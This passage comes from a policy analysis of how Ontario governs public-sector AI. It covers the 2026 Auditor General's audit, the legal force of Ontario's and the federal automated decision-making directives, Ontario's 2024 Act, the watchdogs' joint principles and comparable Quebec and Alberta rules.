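The fullest account of the Directive in practice is the Auditor General's special report of 12 May 2026. The audit ran from January to November 2025, most of the Directive's first year. The auditors interviewed officials, including members of the steering committee, read the Workbook and the Playbook, and tested a selection of AI projects from the previous five fiscal years against the Directive. The report is useful for the particular failures it describes, but it gives no overall compliance rate for those projects.

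The audit found that some 12,000 public servants visited about 400 AI websites in the course of ordinary office work between April and August 2025. Microsoft's Defender security tool scored 244 of these sites five or less out of ten, which the auditors treated as unsafe or unsecured. The ministry had not blocked many of them. It could see which sites staff visited but not whether they uploaded personal information, so the audit shows a risk of leaks but not how much data, if any, got out.

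Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website the government had approved, accounted for about 6% of staff use of such sites. According to internal government presentations obtained by Global News, more than 15,000 civil servants used Copilot each week, the highest figure in Canada. Both figures could be true, since many people can use a tool occasionally and do most of their work elsewhere. Global News also reported that the government bans employees from using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in most cases. The audit suggests that the ban had little effect without a technical block.

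Training didn't make up for the missing controls. A course on responsible AI had been available since January 2024, and the auditors thought it was comprehensive, but it was optional. By August 2025, only 1,800 of 55,000 staff, or 3%, had completed it. The Ontario Directive makes officials responsible for supporting training but doesn't require anyone to take it. The 2023 federal text requires training courses, but only for the systems it covers and only from level III, so it would not have applied to most of these users either.

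The auditors found a gap in the last of the five risk assessment steps, because the ministry had not yet decided who should monitor a project after the steering committee endorsed it, or on what timeline. A ministry would discover through monitoring that its first assessment was wrong, and a process without fixed safeguards depends heavily on it.

The Document Verification Service shows how weak testing can go unchallenged before launch. To register for online services, a person takes a live video, smiling or moving their face on request, and the system confirms their identity with facial recognition. The government expects to use it later for access to services such as social assistance. The ministry relied on two test reports from the vendor and challenged neither. The 2022 report covered 214 people, a group described in the report as "too small", and the 2023 test of the system's defences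 against fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. At the time of the audit, the ministry had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after launch, so some groups could face more rejections or delays without anyone noticing.

The auditors called this non-compliance with Ontario's Directive, which is debatable because the published text says that AI use should be non-discriminatory and that systems should be valid, but never mentions representative test data. The federal Directive is clearer, because it requires departments to test for bias before launch at every impact level. It also requires a department that uses proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it and to let outsiders audit it. Ontario's Directive has no such clause, and the auditors found that the ministry had bought a proprietary product whose reasoning it could not see.

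The audit also covered AI note-taking tools for doctors, which Supply Ontario had evaluated for use across the health sector. In tests, 12 of the 20 approved vendors' systems recorded the wrong drug, yet accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score.

The ministry agreed with all five recommendations addressed to it. It said that it had since blocked high-risk AI websites, that Copilot Chat had reached about 23,000 users a month, and that it was working out how to ensure all staff take the training. For the verification service, it pointed to a phased launch with more diverse testing and to in-person service as an alternative. It also said it bases AI systems on approved data sources, which is a sensible precaution for a chatbot but does little to show whether facial recognition works equally well for everyone. The auditors have not verified any of these steps and plan to follow up in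 two years.

Officials must review Ontario's Directive at least every two years, which gives them a chance to fix problems with it. The first review was due by 1 December 2026. In August 2026, the Government of Ontario's overview of its AI rules did not mention one. The Directive doesn't require officials to publish their reviews, so one may have taken place unannounced.

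## Legal force, and the wider Canadian pattern

Probably nobody outside the government could make Ontario's officials meet that deadline. Ontario's Directive, like the federal one, is an internal order to officials. The cabinet committee that issued each directive gets its power from a general statute about running the public service.

### What backs the two directives

The federal Directive gets its legal authority from section 7 of the Financial Administration Act, according to the 2021 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. That section lets the Treasury Board set administrative policy for the federal public service and doesn't mention algorithms. The Government of Ontario issued its Directive under the Management Board of Cabinet Act, which gives the Management Board a similar role. Ministers could repeal either directive without legislative approval.

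An Ontario ministry that wants an exemption must show exceptional circumstances, consult the ministry responsible for the Directive and take a business case to Management Board. The Directive also allows the board's secretary, a civil servant, to approve exemptions, but it doesn't explain how this power relates to the board's, and nobody has to publish the exemptions.

The 2023 federal text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has no procedure for exempting a single project, although the Treasury Board could presumably waive its own rule. It does exclude whole institutions, including the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other agents of Parliament, which makes sense because their job is to check the government. Agents of Parliament, agencies and Crown corporations (state-owned companies) can still adopt the rules by signing an agreement with the Secretariat.

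Federal sanctions are also firmer. A department that breaks the federal Directive risks "any measure allowed by the Financial Administration Act" that the Treasury Board considers appropriate, and a general compliance framework sets out consequences for institutions and individual officials. Ontario's Directive has no section on consequences. It requires employees to follow the rules, so ordinary workplace discipline presumably applies. The Chief Information Security Officer can stop an activity that poses an imminent and significant security risk, but Ontario's Directive gives no official a similar power over a system that discriminates.

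It is unclear how much the federal threat increases compliance. The Secretariat made higher compliance a goal of its fourth review, which suggests that the threat had not been enough.

### Whether a refused applicant can rely on a directive in court

Canadian lawyers call instruments like these soft law. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Maple Lodge Farms* (1982) that a minister's policy guidelines do not bind the minister as a statute would. A person refused a benefit therefore can't win simply by proving that the department skipped a step in the Directive. They have to seek judicial review, where a judge considers whether the procedure was fair and, under the approach in *Vavilov* (2019), whether the decision was reasonable.

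A directive can still help show whether a decision was fair and reasonable. On fairness, the Supreme Court accepted in *Agraira* (2013) that published guidelines can create a "legitimate expectation" if they describe a procedure clearly and without qualification. The person affected can then insist on that procedure, though not on a particular result. On reasonableness, the Court in *Baker* (1999) used immigration guidelines as an indication of what was reasonable, so an unexplained departure from them counts against the official's decision.

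The federal Directive gives an applicant a stronger argument under these tests. Its duty to explain a refusal at level II and above is specific enough for a judge to tell whether the department had met it. Ontario's promise of "meaningful explanations" is a principle and probably too vague to create an expectation. But a judge might see both directives as instructions to staff rather than promises to the public.

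Scassa, who chairs Ontario's expert group, examined the federal Directive against the doctrines of fairness and reasonableness in a 2021 article in the *UBC Law Review*. These doctrines matter more to an applicant than the Directive does, because they apply even if the department has not completed an Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

They can also make the technology almost irrelevant. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man refused a work permit objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, software that organizes application data for visa officers. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision and held that the refusal's validity depended on whether it was reasonable, regardless of whether AI was involved.

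An applicant in that position needs evidence that the software shaped the outcome. The federal Directive may be most useful in court for providing this evidence, since a published AIA and peer review describe the system's role, its data and its known weaknesses. An Ontario applicant would have at most a short entry on a list, and would have to request the risk assessment under freedom of information law.

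### The 2024 Act

The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) appears to remedy this weakness, because it is a statute and could cover far more bodies than the Ontario Directive. It can apply to ministries, provincial agencies, universities, colleges, hospitals, municipalities, school boards, children's aid societies and, through the boards that oversee them, municipal police services. It does not cover the Legislative Assembly or private companies, although a public body remains responsible when it uses a system that a company built for it.

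Bill 194, which contained the Act, received Royal Assent on 25 November 2024 (Government of Ontario, *Ontario Gazette Volume 157 Issue 49*, 2024). Cabinet then brought sections 1 to 16 into force on 29 January 2025 (Government of Ontario, *Order in Council 361/2025*, 2025). These include all four AI sections, 5 to 8, which are law but don't yet require anyone to do anything.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to see first. Section 5 would require it to inform the public, set up an accountability framework, manage risks and avoid prohibited uses. Section 6 would add disclosure and human oversight. But both sections apply only if cabinet has made a regulation that names the hospital, or hospitals generally, and the circumstances in which the duties apply. Cabinet must also define the risk management steps and any prohibited uses. Sections 7 and 8 contain the powers to make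 these regulations and to set technical standards. Until cabinet makes those regulations, the hospital has no AI duties under the Act.

Cabinet has used the Act's other powers. On 23 March 2026 the province filed one regulation on cyber security and another on children's data, both effective 1 July. Hicks Morley's *Human Resources Legislative Update* (2026) noted that there was none on AI. Hospitals, universities and school boards, among others, must now report critical cyber incidents within 72 hours of confirming them, according to the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page. School boards must give notice when they share a student's personal digital information with an outside app, which would include an AI tutor. In August 2026 the Government of Ontario was still consulting on "potential requirements for the broader public sector", meaning publicly funded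 bodies outside the ministries. The following month the OECD (2026) described the AI part of the Act as a definition and a set of powers to make regulations.

The Law Commission of Ontario, which had asked for legislation in 2021, objected in its 2024 submission that the bill left most of the substance to later regulations. It wanted more of the protections, including those for human rights, in the Act itself. Cabinet can write, weaken or repeal a regulation without a vote in the legislature, so leaving the rules to regulations gives up some of the legislative control that a statute provides.

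The government's published case for the bill answers this only indirectly. The Government of Ontario's *Strengthening cyber security and building trust in the public sector* promised protections for responsible AI use and future regulations developed with public bodies, experts and the public. Leaving the details to regulation makes some sense, since a rule that suits a large hospital could overwhelm a village library, and regulations are easier to adjust as technology changes. But this doesn't explain why the Act itself couldn't require every public body to disclose when AI helps decide someone's case. Nearly two years after the AI sections came into force, the Law Commission's objection looks stronger than it did in 2024.

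Even a full set of regulations would give a refused applicant limited help. Under section 13, a failure to comply with the Act or its regulations does not affect the validity of a decision. Under section 12, nothing in the Act creates a private law duty of care, which makes it harder to sue for negligence. The Act has no fines and no regulator. In one respect, an applicant could be worse off under regulations than under guidelines. A judge can treat a breach of clear guidelines as unfair, but section 13 seems to rule out overturning a decision for breach of an AI regulation alone. General rules of fairness would still apply.

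This Act has no federal counterpart. Some federal statutes mention automated decisions, but mainly to permit them. The Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, for example, allows officers to use automated systems to make decisions and doesn't require an impact assessment first. The federal safeguards are in the Directive, which sets out detailed duties that have no statute of their own. Ontario's AI duties are in a statute but have not yet taken effect.

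### The joint principles of January 2026

On 21 January 2026, before the province had made its AI regulations, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The principles cover the whole public sector, including hospitals and universities. Under them, AI should be valid and reliable, safe, protective of privacy, affirming of human rights, transparent and accountable. In *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*, Scassa wrote that the document fills a gap left by the province's delay, and that she saw "no obvious movement" on the regulations. Her view carries some weight because she advises the government on this subject. The two bodies also had a practical reason to act, since they receive complaints about AI whether or not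 the regulations exist.

The joint principles go further than either directive in several places. Under the principles, institutions should test systems against independent standards before launch and regularly afterwards, assess effects on privacy and human rights, and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. People should be able to choose a human decision-maker for high-risk automated decisions and have at least a right of review for the rest. Staff should be able to report breaches without reprisal to an independent body with power to order changes, but Ontario has no such body for AI as a whole.

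The watchdogs used the 2024 Act's definition of an AI system but read it broadly. They listed spam filters and "automated decision-making systems" among the systems it covers, with no exception for simple ones. Their reading might cover the rules-based benefit software that the Ontario Directive probably doesn't, but it doesn't bind the ministries that apply the Directive.

Institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt the principles. However, the Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission intend to use them when assessing whether an institution's AI complies with privacy and human rights law, which is binding. The Commissioner can investigate how an institution handles personal information, and the Commission can hold inquiries and go to court. An institution that bought a system without independent tests would not break the law just by ignoring a principle, but it would find it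 harder to show that its data were accurate or that it had tried to prevent discrimination.

Scassa notes that the Commissioner has already investigated AI-enabled exam monitoring, AI note-taking for doctors and campus vending machines with face detection. Bill 194 also expanded the Commissioner's powers by amending the province's main privacy law. Since July 2025, institutions under that law have generally had to complete a written privacy impact assessment before they collect personal information, and the Commissioner can order them to change their practices. For now, these privacy amendments probably constrain AI more than the bill's AI provisions do.

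The watchdogs also wrote to the Secretary of Cabinet, the head of Ontario's public service. The letter, published as the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive* (2026), is diplomatic. It describes the principles and the Ontario Directive as complementary and compares them point by point. Most of the comparisons identify something that the Directive lacks:

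- On reliability, institutions should check performance themselves instead of relying on a vendor's assurances. The auditors found a few months later that the ministry had not done this for its facial recognition service.
- On safety, the Directive concentrates on data, while the principles also cover health, economic security and the environment.
- On human rights, officials without more specific guidance may assume that treating everyone the same is enough, which can itself lead to discrimination.
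- On transparency, institutions should be able to account for how a system works, including its training data, as well as disclose that they use it.

The letter sometimes describes the principles as if they were binding, with phrases such as "reconciling these requirements". Its stated aim of avoiding "adding burden to users" is hard to believe, because it also calls for independent testing, several impact assessments and a human alternative to high-risk automated decisions. A ministry could reasonably answer that it will do these things when a regulation requires them.

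### Quebec, Alberta and the lapsed federal bill

The federal government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. It expressly excluded federal government institutions, so a bank could have faced tougher legal penalties over its lending model than a department over its benefits model. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In June 2026 the government followed with a national AI strategy and a privacy bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

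Quebec and Alberta put their rules for public bodies in privacy statutes, and an independent commission or commissioner oversees them. Section 65.2 of Quebec's law on access to documents and personal information has applied since September 2023, and Alberta's Protection of Privacy Act has applied since June 2025. The table shows how each instrument applies to the refused benefit from earlier, again assuming federal impact level II.

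| Instrument | A model recommends refusal and an officer decides | A system refuses with no human involved |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Directive | Notice, an individual explanation and information on how to challenge the refusal | The same |
| Ontario Directive | Public disclosure and a way to ask about the AI | The same |
| Ontario's 2024 Act | Nothing until cabinet makes a regulation | Nothing until cabinet makes a regulation |
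| Quebec's statute | Nothing under section 65.2 | Notice, the reasons and main factors on request, and a chance to put one's case to an employee who can review the decision |
| Alberta's statute | Notice, when the public body collects the information, that it will go into an automated system | The same |

Quebec gives the strongest statutory rights to people refused by a fully automated system. But those rights apply only to decisions "based exclusively on automated processing", so a public body can avoid them by having an officer make the final decision. The federal Directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision. Alberta's notice rule is broader than Quebec's because it extends to systems that generate content, recommendations or predictions, but people who receive only notice don't learn why they were refused.

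Neither province has anything in these provisions as detailed as the federal Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Ontario could combine the two approaches by using its dormant powers to impose duties like the federal ones by regulation, although section 13 would still limit what a court could do about a breach.

### Digital Transformation Canada

Responsibility for the federal Directive may also move to another organization. In September 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada announced Digital Transformation Canada, a new organization that will take over the Canadian Digital Service and the government's shared IT agency, along with "selected functions" from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The announcement doesn't list those functions or mention the Directive. A former senior leader of the Canadian Digital Service wrote in GovInsider's *What it takes for the new Digital Transformation Canada*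 that important questions remained about what would move.

Nothing announced so far takes the Directive away from the Secretariat. The Treasury Board's power to issue it comes from the Financial Administration Act, so moving staff wouldn't transfer that power. The daily work could move more easily. The 2023 text makes the Chief Information Officer of Canada responsible for guidance and for maintaining the AIA. That officer's staff are also rewriting the policy that the Directive falls under, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Modernizing the Policy on Service and Digital*.

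If that work did go to Digital Transformation Canada, the people who maintain the AIA would join an organization whose priorities include buying AI and spreading its use across government. Ontario already combines those roles in one ministry.
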